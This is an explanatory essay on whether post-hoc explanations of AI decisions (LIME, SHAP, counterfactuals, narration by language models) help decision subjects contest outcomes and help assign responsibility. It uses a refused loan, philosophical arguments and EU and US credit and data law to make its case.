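# Superficial explanations of AI decisions and what they can show about responsibility

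## Explanations, responsibility and accountability

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions for an employee to approve. When a decision goes against someone, the organisation often supplies an explanation. In a worked example from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a financial institution refuses a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 a year and $10,000 of existing debt, and the applicant asks why. Software calculates how much each factor contributed to the result: −0.35 for the credit score, −0.25 for the income, −0.15 for the debt and +0.10 for the length of employment. A language model turns these figures into sentences, and the applicant reads that the credit score counted most.

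Suppose that a credit bureau had mistakenly entered a stranger's unpaid debt on the applicant's file, which lowered the score to 580. The model would have approved the loan if the file had been correct, and the applicant lost a house because of the refusal. The applicant now wants to know whether the explanation helps to overturn the refusal, and whether it helps to identify who should answer for the loss.

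Several parties contributed to the refusal. The developer is the organisation that built the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. Here the deployer is the lender, which may have bought the model or built it in-house. An employee of the lender looked at the output and approved it. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

### How explanations are made

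Some models need no separate explanation. A lender could award points for credit score and income, subtract points for debt, and approve everyone above a fixed total. The points table would be both the model and its explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls such models interpretable, meaning that their designers restrict their form so that people can follow them. People cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output, either because the function is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe a credit model they built from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, which is too complicated to follow. Five models each score the applicant, and a small neural network combines the scores.

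Lenders use black-box models because they expect them to predict default better. Rudin thinks this expectation is often mistaken when the inputs are well-defined facts such as age or income. Pratama and Tseng think the models outperform simple credit models by enough that lenders will not give up the advantage. A lender that keeps its black box has to add a post-hoc explanation. Either a separate method or the model itself, when prompted, produces this explanation after the output.

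*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. For the loan, the software would invent many applicants who differ slightly from the real one, run the black box on each, and count those most like the real applicant more heavily. It would then look for the weighted sum of a few inputs that comes closest to the black box's outputs for these invented applicants. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the black box only for applicants similar to this one, and Ribeiro and his co-authors warn that if the model is highly non-linear even there, no faithful explanation of this form may exist.

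*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between the model's average output and its output for this applicant among the inputs. In an invented example with only two inputs, adding the credit score first lowers the expected approval score by 0.50, and adding income then lowers it by another 0.10. Adding income first lowers it by 0.40, and adding the credit score then lowers it by another 0.20. The total is 0.60 either way, but the split depends on the order, so SHAP averages over the orders, attributing 0.35 of the drop to the credit score and 0.25 to income. Four inputs have 24 possible orders. The shares always add up to the full difference, so if the average approval score were 0.80, the four figures in the applicant's explanation would bring it down to 0.15. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the treatment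 of missing inputs is fixed, only one set of shares adds up this way, gives an absent input no share, and never gives an input a smaller share when its contribution grows.

Both methods yield feature attributions, a number for each input. A counterfactual explanation instead states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the same applicant on £45,000. To find such an explanation, the software holds the model f fixed and searches for an altered applicant x′ who gets the desired result y′ while staying close to the real applicant x. It minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d measures the distance between the two applicants and λ rises until the result is near enough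 to y′. The explanation does not describe the model's inner workings, and the paper presents this as an advantage.

Sometimes a language model only puts into words what another method has computed, as in the loan example. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives the language model the three largest SHAP values, the applicant's details beside those of accepted applicants, the predicted probability of a bad outcome and the threshold for refusal. It also includes protected attributes, such as sex or race, that the predicting model never used, so the language model has information that the decision was not based on.

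A language model can also be asked to explain a choice it made itself. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models pick one of several candidate answers to a factual question and say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In a pilot, three models gave a reason of that form in 72.5% of cases when asked for one and in 20.8% when not, so they gave many of these explanations because they were asked. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give a different output, and a different explanation, when given the same input again.

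### Responsibility and accountability

"Who is responsible for the lost house?" can mean three things. Causal responsibility means having helped bring about the harm. The bureau's error, the developer's choice of training data, the lender's threshold, the employee's approval and the model all contributed. Moral responsibility means deserving blame. The model cannot deserve blame because, as the philosopher Trystan Goetze writes in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, no existing computer system is a moral agent. Legal responsibility means liability, which can exist without blame. Goetze recalls a proposal by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in the 1990s to make software developers strictly liable for their products, meaning they would have to answer for harm even when they had done nothing wrong.

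On the usual philosophical view, a person is to blame for an outcome only if they had control over what they did and were in a position to know what they were doing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses these conditions to explain how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, because the operating manual has given the operator the means to predict and control it. If the machine has a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible.

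Machines that learn complicate this division. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. Harm occurs in these cases, but no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

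How far the refused loan falls into that gap depends on the model. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, because nobody can fully check a system that keeps changing. If a credit model stays fixed after training, the developer and the lender can test it on as many files as they like. Even in the elevator case, Matthias allows that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning of its dangers. Any gap therefore concerns responsibility for a single output. The lender can still be judged in the ordinary way for choosing that model, or for giving applicants no way to correct their files.

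Accountability differs from blame, though people conflate the two in everyday speech. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* separates everyday practices of praise and blame from accountability frameworks, the rule-governed arrangements by which institutions reward or sanction conduct. The most widely used definition comes from Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

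By this standard, the lender's letter is at most a first step towards accountability. It gives information, but nobody has held the lender to account unless the applicant or some other body can question the lender about it and a bad answer can have consequences. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general: it gives forums information, but doesn't by itself mean that any of them will scrutinise it. Definitions differ on what the consequences are for. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) presents Bovens's definition alongside that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, in which the sanction is for failing to give an account. Under Lindberg's definition, a lender that explained a terrible decision promptly and in full would face no sanction, though it might face serious consequences under Bovens's.

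Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding the organisation to account, or its head, or any member for the whole, or each individual for their own part. Courts often choose the organisation, so they do not have to find out which official met the conditions for blame. The applicant could therefore have a claim against the lender even if no employee deserved blame for the refusal.

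### Four kinds of superficial explanation

An explanation can sound plausible but be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what produced the output. Rudin argues that any approximation of a black box must be unfaithful somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. Even when the outputs match, the reasons may differ, since a simple model can reach the same predictions from different inputs. Errors can also arise when a language model puts an attribution into prose. In one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, the language model described three factors as raising the applicant's risk, although the attribution method had scored them as lowering it. This is a single case with a small model, so it does not establish how often such errors occur. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found across 18 models that their explanations of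 their own answers helped to predict their behaviour. Some critics call post-hoc explanations insincere as well as unfaithful.

An explanation can also be one of many that fit equally well. Wachter and her co-authors trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what changes would have given one below-average student an average prediction. The answer depended on how they measured the distance between the student's actual data and the altered data. With one measure, the answer was to raise the student's earlier grade average from 3.3 to 5.3 and leave the entrance exam score almost unchanged. With another, it was to leave the grade average alone and raise the exam score from 28 to 33.5. Both answers also changed the student's race from black to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Attribution methods also give different results.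 On Pratama and Tseng's credit model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. A lender with a choice of explanations could use whichever suits it.

Some explanations describe only the model and leave out the people who built and used it. An applicant who is told "Your credit score was 580" doesn't learn why the lender refuses applicants at one level of risk and not another. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call setting that threshold an ethical decision, because it determines how many good applicants the lender is prepared to turn away. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, objects that public debate has focused on the opacity of algorithms and neglected the actors, forums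 and norms that accountability needs. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that the outputs of a racially biased algorithm for allocating healthcare cannot be fully understood without the social structures that shaped them.

Finally, an explanation may have no bearing on whether the decision was right. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, where someone accepts the refusal and wants to know what to change to get a loan later, from contestation, where someone believes the refusal was wrong and wants it overturned. Advice to raise the credit score serves recourse and assumes that the file is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations can at best show that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, which is not enough to overturn the refusal. Wachter and colleagues had hoped for more, partly because a counterfactual can direct people to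 data worth checking. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) takes the middle view that counterfactuals can serve contestation better with additional procedural support. In the loan example, the mention of the credit score might well send the applicant to the bureau, but the proof of the mistake would still be the stranger's debt on the file.

These faults are independent of one another. The points table would be faithful and would allow only one account of how the model reached its total. This applicant would still have been refused if the mistaken score took the total below the cutoff.

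### Where the positions part

Disagreement about what explanations can establish turns on four questions:

- Do explanations report what produced the decision, and how close must they come for the use someone wants to make of them?
- Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong, or does that always take other evidence, such as a corrected file?
- What do explanations do to the people who read them: do applicants appeal more often, do employees trust the output too readily, and does blame land on the right party?
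- When a decision has done harm, what settles responsibility in practice: the explanation, or the records, contracts and liability rules that surround it?

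## The case that explanations make decision-makers answerable

In 2009 Washington, D.C., tried to improve its schools by introducing a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and its developer kept the details private. Teachers who lost their jobs because of its results could find nobody to tell them why. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses their case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which contains the best-developed argument that people are entitled to explanations of such decisions.

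### Planning and objecting

Vredenburgh thinks the teachers lacked "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected. Planning depends on correction, because there is little point in spending years building a credit record if a clerical error can cancel it and nobody will fix the error. People's interest in informed self-advocacy matters most where an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it, as with courts, welfare offices and, if people need credit to get on in life, lenders.

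For Vredenburgh, a right requires more than an interest, because a right limits what decision-makers may do. It has to protect something important and widely shared, do so better than the alternatives, and impose no greater burden than people could reasonably accept. The explanation she has in mind differs from the figures in the loan applicant's letter. A lender would have to give the rule it applies, its main reasons for having that rule, and general information about what leads people to repay their loans, but it would not have to describe what the model computed for this applicant.

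People can sometimes challenge a decision with only evidence of wrongdoing, which might suggest that they don't need an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. All of them used personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment agency based on that one word. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have known what to do with it. Someone who learns that they were turned down for a job because of their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

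Knowing the general rule can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much welfare. It calculated their fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. A hypothetical seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see that it was wrong for them without learning how the system had processed their file. The mistake behind the refused loan is harder to expose this way, because the lender's rule may be sensible and the fault lies in a single entry.

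A simple explanation may be too crude to use, a detailed one may be useless to anyone without a lawyer, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions give a high-level description of their rules and provide free experts to help people use it, much as caseworkers once helped welfare claimants. She thinks an institution should not use a system that imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements if people have no way to learn how to meet its rules. She also accepts that an explanation won't help people overturn a decision if there is no appeals process.

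Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be good to have but doubts that anyone can supply them. A useful explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, and it is unclear whether people can reliably find this in opaque systems. Sometimes even that isn't enough. If a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long loan history, the applicant may still want to know whether loan history counts because it indicates responsible borrowing or because it goes with being well off, which would be a less fair basis for lending. This is a question about reasons, and Taylor thinks it makes no more sense to ask a machine for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained. A right to explanation would also demand far more disclosure than anyone ever required of bank managers. Taylor would instead judge automated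 systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify acting against it.

The objection about reasons works against questioning the model, but Vredenburgh wants to question the lender. Someone there chose to count loan history, or to buy a model that counts it, and can either say why or admit to not knowing. Taylor points out that companies usually keep such reasons secret, but a law could change that. Judging by outcomes also has a weakness, since a lender could have statistics that look fair for every group and still refuse one applicant over a stranger's debt. Taylor leaves open how well judging by outcomes would protect individuals.

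Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most forms of the right. They argue that the popular versions are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at getting people what they want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Part of this dispute is empirical. An applicant who could inspect the file would have discovered the stranger's debt, so that case supports Karlan and Kugelberg. A case in which the lender had the right file but weighed it badly would better support Vredenburgh.

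### The employee who approves the recommendation

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that the employee who approves an AI recommendation needs an explanation as well as the applicant, because otherwise there may be nobody who deserves blame for the decision. They discuss moral responsibility, not legal liability.

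Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender, he is to blame. If a fully automated system rejects her for the same reason, there may be a responsibility gap, as in Matthias's elevator case. The developers may have built the least biased system possible, and so have done nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues think this is bad because people who can be blamed have a motive to take care, and because April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should have someone to hold to account. They therefore want a person to make the final decision in most high-stakes cases, except where there is no time, as in some road emergencies.

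Putting Herbert in charge doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the system recommends rejecting April because it is biased, and Herbert follows the recommendation because he has good reason to trust the system's accreditation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he has no way to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues compare him to someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour. That person is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. If an explanation showed that the system had relied on April's race, Herbert would know that rejecting her on its recommendation was discriminatory. If it listed her university, hobbies and postcode, he might recognise a historically Black university and at least become suspicious.

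In a second version of the case, Herbert disagrees with the system. He has read the ten best applications and put April in the top three because of her grades at Yale, her work experience (some of it abroad), and her knowledge of a foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. The system may have a bug or a bias, or it may have found a pattern that he missed, for example that people with exactly these qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Keeping April on the list could therefore be a mistake that harms the company, while dropping her could wrong her. Herbert has no way to tell which, so Baum and colleagues call either choice arbitrary and conclude that he is not directly responsible for it.

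They think unexplained recommendations are therefore of little use. When a recommendation matches Herbert's own judgment, it doesn't change what he does. When it differs and his own reasons are inconclusive, he has no good basis for choosing between the two, although these are the cases where a recommendation could have improved his decision.

That seems too strong. If the system had been right in 85 of its last 100 disagreements with Herbert, he could reasonably follow it without knowing why. Baum and colleagues concede this, but reply that the two track records may be equally good, or unknown. Hiring is a good example, because a company seldom finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Lenders have much the same problem, since they see which borrowers default but not whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

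On this account, Herbert needs the system's motivating reasons, meaning the information that led to its recommendation. Philosophers distinguish these from justifying reasons, which are facts that count for or against a decision, whether or not they influenced it. A bad motivating reason is especially useful to Herbert because it shows him where the system went wrong. Knowing the motivating reasons also lets him work out what he and the system disagree about. The system may have the wrong figure for April's work experience, or it may have the right figure and give it less weight than he does.

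A counterfactual explanation would be less helpful. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit April, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. The system may have treated the bribe as a sign of bad character, or it may only have stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour. Herbert might agree with only one of these reasons, and he can't tell from the explanation which one the system used.

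The motivating reasons of a complex model are hard to identify, and the model may contain nothing that people would recognise as a reason. Baum and colleagues suggest reading the reasons off a simpler model of the kind that LIME builds. But they also say that a reason explanation must give the information that contributed to the output and not a confabulation. If the simpler model pointed to work experience when the real one relied on April's postcode, Herbert would again be discriminating against her without being in a position to know it, and there would now be a record suggesting that he had checked. So their argument supports post-hoc explanations only if those explanations are faithful on the points that matter morally. A good explanation makes Herbert a candidate for blame, but it doesn't clear everyone else. Baum and colleagues allow that the companies involved may share responsibility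 if they could and should have done more.

### Accuracy and the final decision

Some philosophers think explanations don't matter if the system is accurate enough. On this view, a doctor can rely on a system that they know usually gets the dose right, and patients are worse off if the hospital insists on a less accurate system that it can explain. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts for the sake of argument that only results count. But in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the results depend on how well the person and the system work together.

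People and AI systems often work together badly. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people had to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People without AI advice were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time scored only 53.9%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. Relying more on the system does not always help. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters who had a system with 85% accuracy did worse and spent less time than those who had one with 75% accuracy. In a study by Candelon and colleagues (2023), business consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem it handled badly gave answers 23% worse than consultants who worked without it.

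These experiments show that using an accurate system can leave people's decisions no better, or make them worse. They don't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman reports that in most experiments, feature attributions or counterfactuals made little or no difference to how well people used the system. People also got no better at predicting what the system would do, which he takes to suggest that the explanations gave them no real understanding of it. That reading is reasonable, but it casts doubt on the kind of explanation in the loan applicant's letter. The results were more encouraging in a few studies where explanations made a particular output easier to check. In another study, by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and continued to do so after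 it started making more mistakes.

Buijsman also considers mistakes discovered later. Some can be corrected with a list of the data used. But an applicant may accept every fact in the file and still object to how the lender weighed them, which requires knowing the lender's reasoning. Similarly, a developer who knows why a model failed is more likely to be able to fix it, although Buijsman admits that targeted repairs to neural networks are still difficult.

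Current methods seldom give explanations good enough for this, so a strict rule would keep AI out of many important decisions. Buijsman prefers to change what the AI is used for. One health insurer automatically pays claims that a model scores well and sends the rest to employees, who examine them without AI. Anyone refused can then ask a person who has reasons for the refusal. A lender could do the same, and an employee reading the whole file might notice a debt that didn't belong to the applicant. The employee would still know that the loan hadn't been approved automatically, which could affect their judgement. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system led to better decisions even after allowing for all these problems, there would be no objection based on outcomes. His other arguments, about people's control over their own lives, would still apply.

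### Legal duties to explain

Lawmakers required explanations for credit refusals long before lenders used machine learning. Since 1976 the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the creditor to give the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually considered. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. However, the creditor doesn't have to say why a factor counted against the applicant, so the law doesn't require the kind of justification Vredenburgh wants people to have for the rule.

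A list of principal reasons can also mislead someone who tries to act on it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that such explanations assume the model will stay the same and the rest of a person's life can be ignored. For instance, the loan applicant might change jobs to earn more and lose the credit for length of employment.

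The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms. It held that creditors could not use a model that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still apply, so creditors must still give applicants reasons, but they no longer have that guidance on black-box models. A creditor that breaks the Act, by discriminating or by failing to give proper reasons, can be liable to the applicant for damages. The Act does not make a creditor liable for a properly explained refusal that relied on a mistaken credit file, because a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers errors in those files. Colorado has passed its own law, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

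In the European Union, the main duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is not limited to credit. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed. It clearly covers the decisions defined in Article 22, those based solely on automated processing and with legal or similarly serious effects. This creates a problem for the proposal to put someone like Herbert in charge, because if an employee really makes the final decision, it may no longer be solely automated, and the applicant's claim to an explanation becomes weaker.

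It is also unclear who must explain a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The law firm TLT explains in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* that the court wanted to avoid a gap in which SCHUFA had no duty to explain the decision and the bank lacked the information to do so.

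If the loan had been refused in the EU, the credit bureau might therefore owe the applicant an explanation of the 580 score, depending on how much the lender relied on that score. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", whereas the lender's model in the loan example also used income, debt and length of employment.

The court said more about what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the contract would have cost €10 a month and that the customer's credit score was good. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The controller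 has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor an account of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that says the information contains trade secrets must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

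Neither judgment makes the company that has to explain the decision liable for the harm. Compensation is covered by a separate provision of the GDPR, Article 82, which applies when an organisation has broken the regulation and someone has suffered damage as a result. An explanation might help the applicant find such a breach, for example by revealing that the bureau used inaccurate data, but the claim would be based on the breach and the damage.

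The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. Under Article 18(8), if a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. The right applies even if an employee approved the decision, because the processing only has to be involved. This comes closest to what Vredenburgh wanted, because it combines an explanation with a way to object. Article 18(8) contains no rule on who must pay for a wrong refusal.

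Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the idea beyond credit to decisions that use most of the systems on the Act's list of high-risk applications. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), the deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Because the explanation must cover the decision as well as the system's output, a list of SHAP values would probably not be enough. Developers must separately document their systems and give deployers instructions, including guidance on interpreting the outputs. Article 86 doesn't create a right to compensation, which is left to other law, such as product liability rules.

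It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, which suggests it kept the original date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

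## The case that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations

Lawmakers who require explanations tend to assume that an explanation can give the reasons for a decision. A 2022 Canadian bill, for instance, would have required organisations to state the "reasons or principal factors" that led to a prediction. Baum and colleagues likewise wanted Herbert to learn the system's motivating reasons before acting on its advice. Babic and Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that the leading post-hoc methods cannot provide these reasons.

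Babic and Cohen object that the explanations LIME and SHAP produce are not unique, because several would fit the same decision, that they are insincere, because they need not give the actual reason, and that they come after the fact. They conclude that people cannot use such explanations to plan, to learn why they were refused, or to decide whom to blame. "Insincere" here describes the explanation and does not imply that the software intends to deceive anyone.

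### The invented law school

Babic and Cohen imagine a new law school that wants to automate admissions. It has undergraduate grades and entrance test scores for 150 students, each labelled admissible or inadmissible. The admissible students have an average test score of 168 and an average grade of 3.7, while the others average 162 and 3.3. The groups overlap, since a good student may be ill on the day of the test.

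The school tries two models. A linear model, which takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, makes nine mistakes, admitting eight inadmissible students and rejecting one admissible student. A small neural network, which draws a curved boundary between the groups, makes six mistakes, admitting four inadmissible students and rejecting two admissible ones. The network has a lower error rate, 4% against 6%, but it rejects one more admissible student.

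A school that used a linear rule could publish it. For example, the school might divide the test score by 100, divide the grade by 2, add the results, and admit anyone whose total exceeds 3.5. Someone with a perfect grade of 4.0 would need a test score above 150, and someone with a perfect test score of 180 would need a grade above 3.4. A rejected applicant could work out what to improve and by how much.

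The network has no such formula, because it passes the two numbers through more than a dozen intermediate units. So the school fits a straight line to the curve near one rejected applicant and gives her the line as the reason. The line and the curve almost coincide for applicants with a test score of about 165 and a grade of about 3.6. But at a test score of 175, the line implies that a grade of 3.0 is enough, while the network requires 3.4. An applicant who relied on the line could reapply and be rejected again.

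LIME's defenders could answer that it is only meant to describe the model near one applicant, and would fit a new line for someone with a score of 175. Babic and Cohen think this makes the problem worse. The network rejects an applicant with a score of 170 whom the first line would admit, so the school needs a second line to explain her rejection. But the second line would admit other applicants whom the network rejects. If the applicants compared letters, they would find that neither line explains all the rejections. Babic and Cohen compare the school to someone who turns a man down, saying she never dates men under six feet, and soon afterwards dates a man who is five foot eight.

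The comparison is not quite fair. A curve has different slopes in different places, so the school can fit two different lines to it, each accurate near the point where it was fitted. The woman broke a general rule she had stated, but the school does that only if it presents the line as its rule for everyone. In Babic and Cohen's account, it admits that the line is "not the actual formula used". The problem with planning is harder to answer. An applicant who hopes to raise her score from 165 to 175 intends to move away from the only region where the line is reliable, and she can't tell from her letter how far that region extends.

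### The parole clerk

In another of their examples, a judge refuses someone parole, and the defendant asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency certificate in prison. This defendant had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But the certificate may have had nothing to do with the decision, since on other days the judge has released people without one. The defendant may now spend a year studying for it in vain, and a campaign group may waste its efforts challenging a policy the judge doesn't have.

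If everyone released that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk would have ignored the pattern, knowing that judges don't base parole decisions on clothing. An explanation algorithm lacks this knowledge, and Babic and Cohen say it could rate the two patterns equally good. They think it would be more honest to tell the defendant that nobody knows why the judge refused parole, but that the decision is defensible on several grounds.

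However, the clerk has only a list of past decisions, whereas LIME can run the model on any number of invented cases, including this defendant with and without the certificate. If the model ignores T-shirts, changing the T-shirt won't change its output. Coincidences like the clerk's are a greater danger when someone has to explain a system from its past outputs alone.

This may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered even after they allowed for age and criminal record, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. Because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, a linear model could wrongly attribute part of the effect of age and criminal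 record to race. If so, the journalists had not found out how COMPAS calculated its scores, though the scores could still be unfair to Black defendants.

Some legal scholars reply that a decision needs only a good reason, whether or not it was the actual one. Babic and Cohen answer with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says he did so because the gap between the planes had grown. Both would be good reasons, but the next time they meet cloud, the second pilot will not expect the leader to slow down and may crash into him. Babic and Cohen also imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences. Each sentence looks justified on its own because the judge always cites the defendant's lack of remorse, but the judge never cites this against white defendants.

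Courts accept this risk because people often don't know their own motives, and the law cannot require the impossible. Babic and Cohen think the law can require more of algorithms, since a developer can choose a model whose workings can be inspected.

### From insincerity to blame

People who blame someone usually care why that person acted. Babic and Cohen describe a doctor who orders needless tests to increase the bill and still deserves blame after finding a tumour by luck. Another doctor acts well in removing a growth on good evidence that it is malignant, even though it turns out to be harmless. Babic and Cohen argue that blame responds to motivating reasons, which post-hoc methods don't supply, so the explanations these methods produce cannot support blame. If a patient gets a low place on a kidney waiting list and the explanation mentions gender, a patients' group may condemn the algorithm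 as sexist even if gender had no effect on the ranking.

Blame does not always depend on motives, though. A lender that gave applicants no way to correct their files could be negligent even if it had no bad reason for refusing anyone. To establish negligence, the applicant would need to know what the lender failed to do. Babic and Cohen's claim fits discrimination better, because the wrong in discrimination is often that someone acted for a bad reason.

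Post-hoc methods can sometimes find the actual reason. Babic and Cohen say that an algorithm's motivating reasons are roughly the factors that causally connect its inputs to its output. By that standard, a counterfactual explanation can give a real reason, provided someone has run the altered application through the model and seen the result change. Babic and Cohen direct their criticism at LIME and similar methods, but even the law school's straight line is roughly accurate for applicants near the average. Experiments are needed to find out how often the explanations in use are faithful, and an applicant who receives one usually can't check it.

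The assumption that an algorithm has motivating reasons at all is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines these, roughly, as the reasons for which someone acts. Constantine Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (2021), distinguishes them from reasons why something happens. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence, but it isn't a reason for which he stayed away. A machine's programming and surroundings explain its behaviour in the same way that oversleeping explains his absence. The credit score of 580 would then explain the refusal much as a flat battery explains why a phone switched off.

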